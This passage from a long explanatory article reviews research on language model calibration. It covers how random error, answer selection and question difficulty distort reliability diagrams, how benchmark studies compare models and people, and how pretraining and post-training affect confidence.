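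To show that a model is calibrated well enough, one has to reverse the test by assuming that the model is miscalibrated by more than some tolerance and checking whether the data rule this out. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, developed confidence bands that allow such a test for the whole curve, with a guarantee that holds for any sample size. The bands require only the assumption that the observed frequency doesn't fall as the stated probability rises. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a similar pair of tests for a wider class of predictions, one that starts by assuming calibration and one that tries to show it.

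A simpler version works for the pooled gap. Model B's 90% interval runs from −2.6 to 3.4 points. At the 5% level, this rules out an average bias of 4 points or more in either direction, but not a bias of 3.

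## Can random error in a model's own estimates look like a bias?

The tests so far treat the outcomes as the only source of chance, but a model's confidence can also contain random error. A language model that samples its words may write 70% the first time it gets a question and 85% the next. Asking more questions reduces the chance scatter in each bin's accuracy but not the random error in the confidence, because each new question brings a new error. The gaps this error produces are as large with a million questions as with a thousand, so they become statistically significant once there are enough answers.

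Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two types of question. It has good grounds for 60% confidence on one type and 80% on the other, and it is right 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. Each time it reports its confidence, a random error makes the number 10 points too high or too low, equally often.

| Reported confidence | Well-founded confidence | Share of answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
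| 50% | 60% | 25% | 60% | −10 |
| 70% | 60% or 80%, equally often | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 25% | 80% | +10 |

The curve is too flat, with a slope of about 0.45 on the log-odds scale. ECE is 5 points however many questions the model answers. But average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the pooled gap between them is zero.

The tilt arises because sorting answers by reported confidence also sorts them by error. Every report of 90% contains an upward error, and every report of 50% contains a downward one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The reports really are miscalibrated, since answers reported at 90% are correct only 80% of the time. But the model's underlying judgment isn't too extreme, and removing the noise alone would fix the curve.

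### One set of judgments, two verdicts

Two bodies of psychological research seemed to contradict each other. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions plotted people's judgments against the objective probabilities of events and found the judgments too close to 50%, while those studying calibration plotted how often people were right against the probabilities they gave and found the judgments too extreme. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which random error disturbs true judgments.

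*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) models a person's reported probability as R = g(X, E), where X is the person's underlying confidence, E is a random error, and g is a function that rises with X. The error needn't be additive. It can enter while the person searches memory or turns a feeling of confidence into a number.

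An example with a larger error than the one in the table shows how the same set of reports can lead to both verdicts. Suppose a model has good grounds for assigning a probability of 90% to half of a set of events and 10% to the other half. One time in eight, it confuses an event with its opposite and reports 10% instead of 90%, or the reverse.

- Sorted by well-founded probability, the events at 90% get an average report of 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80%. The model looks too cautious.
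- Sorted by report, the events at 90% consist of seven-eighths that happen 90% of the time and one-eighth that happen 10% of the time. Together they happen 80% of the time, so the model looks too extreme.

Only the second plot is a reliability diagram. For most questions, such as how a court will rule, it is the only plot available because nobody knows the true probability. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the events. Ariely and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people learned to use a bone-density reading to judge whether a skeleton was male. The readings came from two known distributions, so the experimenters could calculate the correct probability for each one. Individual estimates varied widely around the correct values, but the average over 20 people lay on the diagonal. Everyone had the same training and saw the same readings, so averaging removed error without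 adding knowledge.

### Noise that pulls estimates towards 50%

In the first example, averaging many reports on the same question would recover the well-founded 60% or 80%. Some noise doesn't average out. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe a person who estimates the probability of an event by counting the remembered episodes in which it occurred. Each episode carries a mark for "occurred" or "didn't occur", and the person misreads any given mark with a small probability d. If a share p of the episodes really contain the event, the person correctly counts 1 − d of those and wrongly counts d of the rest:

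expected estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

If each mark has the same chance, d = 0.1, of being misread as the other kind, a true 90% becomes 82% on average, a true 10% becomes 18%, and 50% stays the same. The estimates shift toward 50% because when nearly all the marks are of one kind, nearly all the misreadings go in the same direction. Averaging a thousand estimates of a true 90% reduces the scatter but still gives about 82%.

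These estimates always look too cautious when plotted against the true probability. On a reliability diagram they can look either too cautious or too extreme, because individual estimates also scatter around their average. With ten remembered episodes and d = 0.1, the scatter has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. If the true probabilities of the events have a standard deviation below about 24 points, the scatter outweighs the pull toward 50%, and a straight line fitted to the diagram is flatter than the diagonal, so the estimates look too extreme. If the true probabilities vary more than that, the line is steeper than the diagonal and the estimates look too cautious.

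Costello and Watts's model also suggests a way to detect the noise before outcomes are known. The estimates for n mutually exclusive events should add up to more than the estimate that one of them will happen, with an average excess of (n − 1)d. With five election candidates and d = 0.05, that is 20 percentage points. Checking whether the estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% would not detect the noise, because the two errors cancel on average. Costello and Watts used such cancellations to test the model on people. They added the estimates for two events, A and B, then subtracted the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". The result should be zero under probability theory, and it should also average zero under the model because the noise terms cancel. In two experiments, people's combined estimates were close to the values probability theory requires, even where the separate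 estimates were biased.

### How selection makes the error one-sided

The errors described so far produce uniform overconfidence in a chosen answer only when the model picks the answer it rates most probable and reports that probability, as it does in most tests of language models.

Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely to be right given what the model knows. The model's estimate for the first answer is randomly either 40% or 60%, and its estimate for the second is the remainder. Each estimate averages 50%, which is correct. But the model picks the answer with the higher estimate, so it always states 60% and is right half the time. The gap is +10 points on every question. The pooled test from the previous section would detect this gap, and no gap in the other direction would cancel it.

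Selection has this effect only when the error is large enough to change which answer comes out on top. If the well-founded probabilities are 80% and 20% and the estimates are off by 10 points, the model picks the same answer every time. It then states 70% or 90%, with an average of 80%, and is right 80% of the time. A test that mixes the two sorts of question in equal numbers gives this diagram:

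| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | +10 |
| 70% | 25% | 80% | −10 |
| 90% | 25% | 80% | +10 |

Average confidence is 70% and accuracy is 65%. A single source of noise has produced an irregular curve and a pooled gap of 5 points.

The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally likely and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of two estimates is too high by 5.6 points on average, and the highest of four by 10.3.

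Random error can also make a model look overconfident when its confidence is measured by how often its sampled answers agree. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and each is equally likely to be right. The more common answer will make up 62% of ten runs on average, or 54% of 100 runs, but it will be right only half the time. Part of the overconfidence in such a test therefore comes from the small number of runs.

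Converting event probabilities to confidences is also a form of selection. For the model that mixes up one event in eight, the conversion turns a symmetric error into a uniform bias of 10 points.

Without selection, symmetric random error in the written number doesn't change average confidence, so it can't by itself explain the 9-point gap between confidence and accuracy that Michael and colleagues found. The upper limit of the scale would, if anything, narrow the gap, because a report that should be 98% has little room to err upward.

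### Error that is fixed during fitting

Random error can also enter during training, through the particular examples a model happens to learn from. This error is the same each time someone asks the same question.

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data come from a true logistic model and there are many more examples than weights. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and treats the sum as the log odds of "yes". The fitted model was overconfident at every probability above 50% and, by symmetry, below it. The error is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is now the number of weights and n the number of examples. In a simulation with 100 weights and 2,000 examples, the curve lay below the diagonal at all confidence levels. Overconfidence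 in neural networks is commonly attributed to their being large enough to memorize their training data, which rewards ever more extreme probabilities, but this far simpler model has the same fault.

The proof contains a formula for the average frequency behind a stated probability, and the formula shows where the error comes from. The weights form an arrow in d dimensions. If the fitted arrow differs from the true one, then among the cases with a given stated probability:

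true log odds = (true length ÷ fitted length) × cos θ × stated log odds + random remainder

θ is the angle between the arrows, and the remainder has a standard deviation of sin θ times the true length. A fitted arrow that is too long, or that points slightly the wrong way, makes the stated log odds too extreme. For example, if the true length is 2, the fitted length is 2.2 and cos θ = 0.95, the formula shrinks the log odds of a stated 90% from 2.2 to about 1.9, or 87%. Averaging over the remainder lowers the frequency further, to about 85%.

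The calibration error has a consistent sign only when the number of weights grows along with the data. In the classical setting, where the number of weights stays fixed as the data grows, the error at a given probability is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different curve for turning the sum into a probability, and the model fitted with it was underconfident at some levels. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization (a penalty on large weights, which usually reduces the problem). It doesn't cover language models, but it shows that uniform overconfidence can arise from estimation error alone, even in a model with the right form and plenty of data.

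### Is the overconfidence only an artifact?

In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues accept that the two plots look different but reject the conclusion that Erev and colleagues drew. Average confidence minus accuracy is the same whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. They argue that if the same data look overconfident in one plot and underconfident in the other, the cause is an unsuitable index, such as the slope of the curve. Brenner returned to the dispute with a direct critique, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000).

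In one experiment, students read a short personality profile and predicted how people with that profile had answered a questionnaire. Their average confidence was 72.1%, and their accuracy was 59.6%. Swapping the axes of the reliability diagram can't remove this 12.5-point gap, because it is a difference between overall averages.

This objection works against the tilt in the first example, where average confidence minus accuracy is correctly zero, but it works less well against selection. The model that confuses one event in eight has a gap of 10 points on the confidence scale, although all its underlying judgments are well founded. In the students' experiment, if every question had been a coin flip, random errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 16 points for selection alone to produce the whole gap. That is large but not absurd, and we can only tell whether the errors were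 that large by measuring how much people's estimates vary.

Part of the disagreement is about what "overconfidence" means. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in Judgment*, objects that those who call overconfidence an artifact seem to mean something quite different by the term from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. When an event-probability curve lies below the diagonal everywhere, Ariely and colleagues call this a bias towards judging statements true, not overconfidence.

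Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, side with the error theorists on general-knowledge questions. On a scale from 50% to 100%, they point out, error in the reported number rotates the curve around roughly 75%. People who say 50% are right more than half the time and people who say 100% are sometimes wrong, even if the judgments underneath are unbiased. An error model fitted to almost 40,000 responses from their laboratory followed the observed curve with a typical deviation of only 3 points. A close fit shows that error could have produced the curve, though not that it did, since a real tendency to extreme judgments would also flatten it. (The ends of the scale have a further effect, which makes the direction of the average error depend on how hard the questions are.)

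Juslin and colleagues also distinguish two sources of regression. One is measurement error, which would disappear with perfect measures of confidence and accuracy. The other would remain even then, because the true averages of confidence and accuracy are only loosely related across people or subjects.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, give a method for separating noise from bias in a given set of data. They calculate how much overconfidence perfectly calibrated judgments would appear to have once random error is added, and count only overconfidence beyond that amount as bias. In the first example, random error alone lowers the frequency at a stated 90% to 80%. If the observed frequency were 72%, 10 points of the 18-point gap would be noise and 8 would be bias.

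They applied the method to people who judged statements about which of two American cities was larger, and found clear overconfidence beyond what error would produce. Ariely and colleagues, who later used the full data set to study averaging, reported that this was true of the vast majority of the respondents whom the method covered. Two of the researchers who found this excess, Wallsten and Budescu, had also helped develop the original error theory.

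### Asking again and averaging

A more direct test is to repeat the questions and average the answers. Ariely and colleagues had 64 people judge 200 statements about city populations twice each, and averaged each person's two estimates. The calibration curve hardly changed, and the Brier score went from 0.252 to 0.250, which is no better than answering 50% every time. Averaging the estimates of two people lowered it to 0.234, because two people also know different things.

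This suggests that the overconfidence was mostly real, but averaging two estimates removes only half of the error variance, and people may have remembered their earlier answers. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because averaging two estimates always lowers the Brier score by a quarter of their average squared difference. A person's repeated estimates had a correlation of only 0.66, so averaging them should have lowered the score by about 0.02, ten times the reported change. Ariely and colleagues also found the result puzzling and suggest that two repeats may be too few to have an effect.

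Language models suit this test better than people do. They can answer the same question a hundred times, and in separate sessions they have no memory of earlier answers. The procedure would be:

1. Put each question to the model many times, in a new session each time.
2. Each time, record the probability of every option or of one fixed answer, not of whichever answer the model favors in that run.
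3. Average the probabilities for each question, and only then choose the answer with the highest average.
4. Redraw the diagram and compare its slope and pooled gap with those from single runs.

Step 2 matters because averaging the stated confidence doesn't remove the effect of selection. In the example with two equally likely answers, the model states 60% in every run, so the average is also 60%. Averaging its estimates for the first answer gives the correct 50%.

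In the first example of this section, a straight line fitted to the single reports has a slope of 0.5 on the ordinary probability scale. Averaging two reports per question raises the slope to 0.67, four to 0.80, ten to 0.91 and 25 to 0.96. Plotting the slope against the number of repeats shows whether there are enough repeats. If the slope is still rising, some of its shortfall from 1 is due to noise that more repeats would remove. If it levels off below 1, the remaining shortfall has another cause.

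The average of many runs isn't always the best summary. For the model that confuses one event in eight, the average is 80% for events that happen 90% of the time, so averaging replaces 10 points of overconfidence with 10 points of underconfidence. The median would be 90%, which is correct. With noise of the kind Costello and Watts describe, the median would stay near 82%, so neither the average nor the median would help.

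Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal random error in token probabilities, because the output layer gives the same numbers each time, apart from small computational differences. To estimate that error, researchers would have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the options.

A gap that remains after averaging over runs can be a uniform bias or an error that the model repeats in every run. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date will give it with the same confidence each time. Such errors may be random across questions, like the misfitted weights in logistic regression, and they flatten the reliability curve as noise does. Averaging over different wordings of a question removes them only if the model's error changes with the wording.

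## Does the direction of the error depend on how hard the questions are?

Even if repeated questioning shows that a model's gap between confidence and accuracy isn't just noise, the gap may not have the same sign on other questions. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff highlighted it in 1977 using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. According to Juslin and colleagues, overconfidence in those results changed to underconfidence where people got about 75% of the questions right.

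The effect appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. In the extreme case, a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, so it is underconfident on any set where it gets more than 80% right and overconfident on any set where it gets less.

### How pooling hides two opposite errors

Suppose a model answers 400 easy questions and 400 hard ones. Gaps are in percentage points.

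| Stated confidence | Right, easy set | Gap | Right, hard set | Gap | Right, both sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 of 100 (85%) | −20 | 110 of 200 (55%) | +10 | 195 of 300 (65%) | 0 |
| 75% | 85 of 100 (85%) | −10 | 65 of 100 (65%) | +10 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0 |
| 85% | 180 of 200 (90%) | −5 | 75 of 100 (75%) | +10 | 255 of 300 (85%) | 0 |

On the easy set, the model is right 87.5% of the time with an average confidence of 77.5%, so it is underconfident by 10 points. On the hard set, it is right 62.5% of the time with an average confidence of 72.5%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. Accuracy differs by 25 points between the sets, but confidence differs by 5. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy are more than four standard errors from zero, and ECE is 10 points on each set. But combining the sets puts every point in the reliability diagram exactly on the diagonal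 and reduces ECE to zero.

The combined diagram is correct for someone who asks easy and hard questions in equal numbers and can't tell them apart, but it misleads anyone who asks only hard ones. The same model looks overconfident by 5 points when three-quarters of the questions are hard, and underconfident by 5 when three-quarters are easy. A correction fitted to the equal mix would change nothing, though separate corrections for each source of questions could help.

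### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues found an average gap of 9 points between the models' confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%), but the models were overconfident on some question sets and underconfident on others. They preregistered the study, publishing their planned analyses before running it. Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The table averages the published results over all 11 models.

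| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

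The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Counting every question equally gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which don't quite match the headline averages but leave the same 9-point gap. Counting every set equally gives a gap of 7 points. BoolQ and HaluEval supply 68% of the questions, and the models were overconfident on both.

HaluEval's 52% is the share of supplied answers that were correct, not the models' own score, so it doesn't belong on the same scale of difficulty. Its 17-point gap is a shift in event probabilities rather than a misjudgment of how hard the task was.

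The 59% for LSAT-AR is also misleading, because no model scored close to it. On the same 86 puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 got 95% to 97% right, with gaps between −15 and +4 points. The other seven models got 29% to 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The errors were larger for the models for which the puzzles were hard.

For two models, the direction of error was nearly the same on every set. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, was overconfident on all six, by 2 points on SAT-EN and by 55 on LSAT-AR. This agrees with the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), which describes overconfidence as general in smaller models and limited to difficult tasks in larger ones. The other model, o3, was never overconfident by more than 2 points, and it was underconfident by 15 to 22 points on the three sets where it did best.

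### Varying the difficulty of a single task

Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which the task stays the same. A prompt might say that an American man has lived to at least 25 and ask at what age he will die. The model gives an age and the probability that its guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth.

Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability. If the person has reached age a and the model guesses age k with radius r, then:

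actual probability = Σ (chance of living from a to i) × (chance of dying at age i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

The chance of living from age a to age i is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. A 20-year radius is therefore very easy for someone who has already reached 80, while a 1-year radius is very hard for a young adult.

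Most tests compare confidence with right and wrong answers, which vary by chance. LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability, so the binomial standard errors of the earlier tests don't apply. Michael and colleagues' preregistered plan was to score the answers as right or wrong, and they list the change as a departure.

At the 1-year radius, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, an overconfidence of about 25 points. At the 20-year radius, average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, an underconfidence of about 12 points. The direction of the error changed because confidence rose by 46 points while the actual probability rose by 82.

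The best possible guesses would have had an average probability of 56.8%, and ten of the 11 models came within 4 points of that, so poor guesses don't explain these errors. The models differed far more in confidence, which averaged 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on question difficulty to measure how strongly the model reacted to difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as it should when questions get harder, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all.

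| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Difficulty coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models had almost no average bias and only a weak hard-easy effect. Claude 3 Haiku, with a coefficient of 0.996, gave about the same confidence at every radius. However, the coefficients of the reasoning and chat models overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. The chat group also contains the smallest model and some of the oldest, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between the groups.

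Another possible cause is memorization, since the life tables are public. Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the models tested, judged whether each response showed knowledge of specific table values. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in under 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. Among responses with no such evidence, the average coefficients were almost unchanged, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. Only 35 to 45 of these responses came from each of the first three models, so this check rests mainly on the two Claude reasoning models. Their coefficients were 0.177 and 0.264, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for five of the six chat models.

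Rounding can't explain the hard-easy effect, because rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, far less than the 25-point gap at the narrowest radius. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its answers, and its answers still varied with difficulty much more than those of most chat models.

All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures for particular models may not hold for their successors. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks divided into standard and hard. The average size of the gap shrank as models got larger on standard tasks, but even large models remained badly miscalibrated on hard ones. Confidence was almost always too high, even on the standard tasks, so the study gives little support for underconfidence on easy questions. The models rated their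 confidence from 1 to 10, and treating these ratings as probabilities requires an assumption that asking directly for a percentage would avoid.

### Comparisons with people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 94.8% of high-school biology questions correctly, with an ECE of 2.9 points, and 35.0% of expert chemistry questions, with an ECE of 48.5 points. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so GPT-4o's average confidence in expert chemistry was at most 83.5%. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, its average confidence was close to that limit, only 8 to 14 points lower than in high-school biology, while its accuracy was about 60 points lower.

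Xu and colleagues conclude that models react less to difficulty than people do. Their human data come from a 2008 study by Moore and Healy, whose questions were no longer available, so the people and the models answered different questions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in sensitivity comes from the questions.

Under an ordinary prompt, Xu and colleagues' models showed little of the underconfidence that Michael and colleagues found. On high-school and college biology, where the models got 87% to 96% of questions right, ECE was between 1 and 4 points, so any underconfidence was at most 4 points. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which Michael and colleagues found underconfident by 14 points on SAT-EN, where it got 93% right. The difference may be partly due to the response format. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, adding up to 100%,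 while Xu and colleagues asked only for confidence in the chosen answer. Having to assign some probability to each wrong option may lower the probability given to the chosen one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same format produced underconfidence of only 5 points on SciQ and large overconfidence on LSAT-AR.

Xu and colleagues also asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, and had them answer the questions in a separate prompt. This cut GPT-4o's ECE in expert chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1 points. But Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE in college biology rose from 4.2 to 17.1, and they acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. A method that mainly lowers confidence reduces error on hard question sets but increases it on easy ones.

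In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models and people on questions from the same source. They applied rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to generate 10,000 yes-or-no questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. People answered 2,000 of them, under payment rules that rewarded reporting their confidence honestly. The last two columns give the gap at stated confidences of 100% and 90%, estimated from a straight line fitted to each set of answers.

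| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Slope of accuracy against confidence | Gap at 100% | Gap at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 1.36 | +57 | +61 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 2.57 | +20 | +36 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 2.77 | +14 | +32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 1.46 | +17 | +22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 0.67 | +35 | +32 |
| People | 66% | 70% | about 0.5 | +19 | +14 |

In every model except Llama 3.2, overconfidence grew as stated confidence fell. When GPT-4o's stated confidence was 10 points lower, its accuracy was 26 points lower. People showed the opposite pattern. They were overconfident when they said 100%, but were right 54% of the time when they said 50%.

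Differences in study design explain most of the apparent conflict with Michael and colleagues, who found that models became underconfident on some questions. Sun and colleagues sorted answers by stated confidence, not by difficulty, and their questions were hard for every model. A slope above 1 means that confidence varies too little compared with accuracy, which also causes the hard-easy effect. On easier questions, the same narrow range of confidence could have been too low.

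Symmetric random error in the stated numbers also can't explain the steep slopes, because it flattens the curve, as the previous section showed, though it could partly explain people's slope of 0.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least are also worst at noticing what they don't know. Their data don't test this explanation directly. For GPT-4o and o1, confidence accounts for only about 7% of the variation in correctness, and most answers had a confidence close to the average, so the fitted lines give little information about answers with confidence well below 90%.

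The pattern matters for users because a stated confidence of 85% sounds cautious. In a second experiment, people saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing the answer didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if they also saw the model's confidence.

### Could the choice of questions explain the effect?

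In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that overconfidence could result from how researchers choose questions. Suppose someone judges which of two countries has more people by picking the one they have heard more about. If this rule works for 80% of all pairs of countries, 80% is the right confidence. But if a test writer prefers surprising pairs, the rule may work for only 60% of the pairs on the test. The person then looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although their confidence matches how well the rule works in general.

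Several studies found that overconfidence shrank or vanished when researchers drew questions at random from a defined population. Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that these random samples were easier, so the result was only the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-option general-knowledge questions and found a difference in overconfidence between random and selected samples that difficulty alone couldn't explain.

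The objection applies to language models too. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two collections of short factual questions. On NaturalQuestions-open, it was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. On SimpleQA, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 87%. A researcher could report a gap of 3 points or of 56 just by choosing between the collections. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered only 35% of yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would get about 50% right. Something about those questions regularly led the model to the wrong answer. Since confidence in the chosen answer to a yes-or-no question shouldn't be below 50%, the model was bound to be overconfident by at least 15 points.

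Juslin and colleagues add that the hard-easy effect can be an artifact. One cause is that the confidence scale is bounded, running from 50% to 100% for questions with two options. Average confidence therefore can't be too high on a set where someone gets everything right, or too low on a set where they get half right. Any error in reported confidence then produces underconfidence on very easy sets and overconfidence on very hard ones.

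Sorting subjects by accuracy can also create a hard-easy effect. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time in every subject and always states 75%. With 50 questions per subject, chance alone will often give scores of about 69% or 81%. Low-scoring subjects then look hard and the model looks overconfident on them, while high-scoring subjects look easy and the model looks underconfident. This happens because the same chance error affects both the measured difficulty and the gap between confidence and accuracy. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both artifacts in the human data, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

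Sorting by accuracy can't explain much of what Michael and colleagues found across question sets. Chance error in accuracy is about 5 points on LSAT-AR, where seven models had gaps of 26 points or more, and under 1 point on SciQ. The 100% limit on confidence is a more serious concern for the easy sets, because a model that gets 97% right can't be overconfident by more than 3 points. A few points of underconfidence on SciQ are therefore weak evidence of anything, though o3's 15 points are harder to dismiss.

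LifeEval addresses more of the objection because nobody picked its questions for being surprising, its difficulty comes from life tables instead of the model's own answers, and only the age, sex and radius change. The limits of the confidence scale can still skew the errors, since a reported confidence that should be 10% has more room to be too high than too low, but this doesn't explain Claude 3 Haiku's nearly constant confidence. The chat models' weak response to difficulty is therefore real, at least on this task. LifeEval may even be a lenient test, because its prompt states the radius, while a logic puzzle gives no such clue to its difficulty.

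LifeEval doesn't show whether models are overconfident on average. Its overall gap of +7 points depends on using four radii in similar numbers. With only the 20-year radius, the same models would have been underconfident by about 12 points. None of these studies drew its questions at random from those people ask chatbots, so they can't show which error a typical user meets more often.

### What a benchmark result has to include

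Before calling overconfidence a property of a model, researchers should report the model's accuracy, its average confidence and the signed gap between them for each question set separately, along with the number of questions in each set. They should also say how they chose the questions, including whether anyone kept a question because models had got it wrong. At least one set should be easy enough for the model to get 90% or more right, since a test of only hard questions can hardly reveal underconfidence.

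The measure of difficulty should not come from the answers under test. For questions without known probabilities, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of models other than the one under test that get a question wrong. This also avoids relying on human judgments of difficulty, which correlated only moderately with the models' failures (0.35 and 0.54 on two collections of math problems). Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between people's and models' average confidence in the same questions.

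The report should also include how confidence was obtained. Bao and colleagues gave a model each problem in seven wordings and found that disagreement among its answers correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, while average uncertainty in the token probabilities correlated at only about 0.25. A model could therefore show a stronger hard-easy effect with one kind of confidence than with another.

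If confidence exceeds accuracy on every set from the easiest to the hardest, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B, it is reasonable to call the model overconfident. If confidence is above accuracy on some sets and below it on others, the result to report is how much confidence changes with accuracy, along with the accuracy at which the two are equal.

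## What in training makes models overconfident?

When a model is overconfident on easy and hard questions alike, its training may be the cause. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (more next-word prediction, but on example answers) followed by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. Unlike pretraining, most reinforcement learning doesn't penalize misplaced confidence.

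### Why next-word training calibrates token probabilities

Pretraining minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives the first word a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 at 50%, 0.76 at 90%, and 1.39 at 99%. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency, and it rises steeply as the model becomes overconfident.

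*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole responses. For the responses to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. If the probabilities of these responses are multiplied by a factor s and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the loss at s = 1 changes with s at a rate equal in size to δ. So if δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. A large model can represent such a simple rescaling, so training should bring δ close to zero.

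The argument applies particularly well to a uniform bias, because one simple adjustment would reduce it, and less well to irregular miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues note that δ, which uses a single threshold, is a weaker test than ECE, and even a model that gives every response the same probability passes it.

Minimizing log loss calibrates a model to its training text, which may repeat a popular mistake. It also doesn't guarantee calibration on new cases when data are scarce. The logistic regression that Bai and colleagues studied minimized log loss and was still overconfident.

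A model with calibrated next-word probabilities isn't necessarily calibrated on whole answers, since one answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups responses by meaning and finds that base models, including those with a billion weights or fewer, are well calibrated on answers too. It proposes that this happens when the model already has a probability for each possible answer before it starts to write.

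Overconfidence may exist even before training. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, found that a neural network's random starting values can already make it overconfident, and that a short warm-up on random noise reduces the problem, according to the Latvian news site Press.lv's report on their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The report mentions no test on language models. The explanation is hard to apply to them because base models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, which follows the random start.

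### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example. Its calibration plots for multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward.

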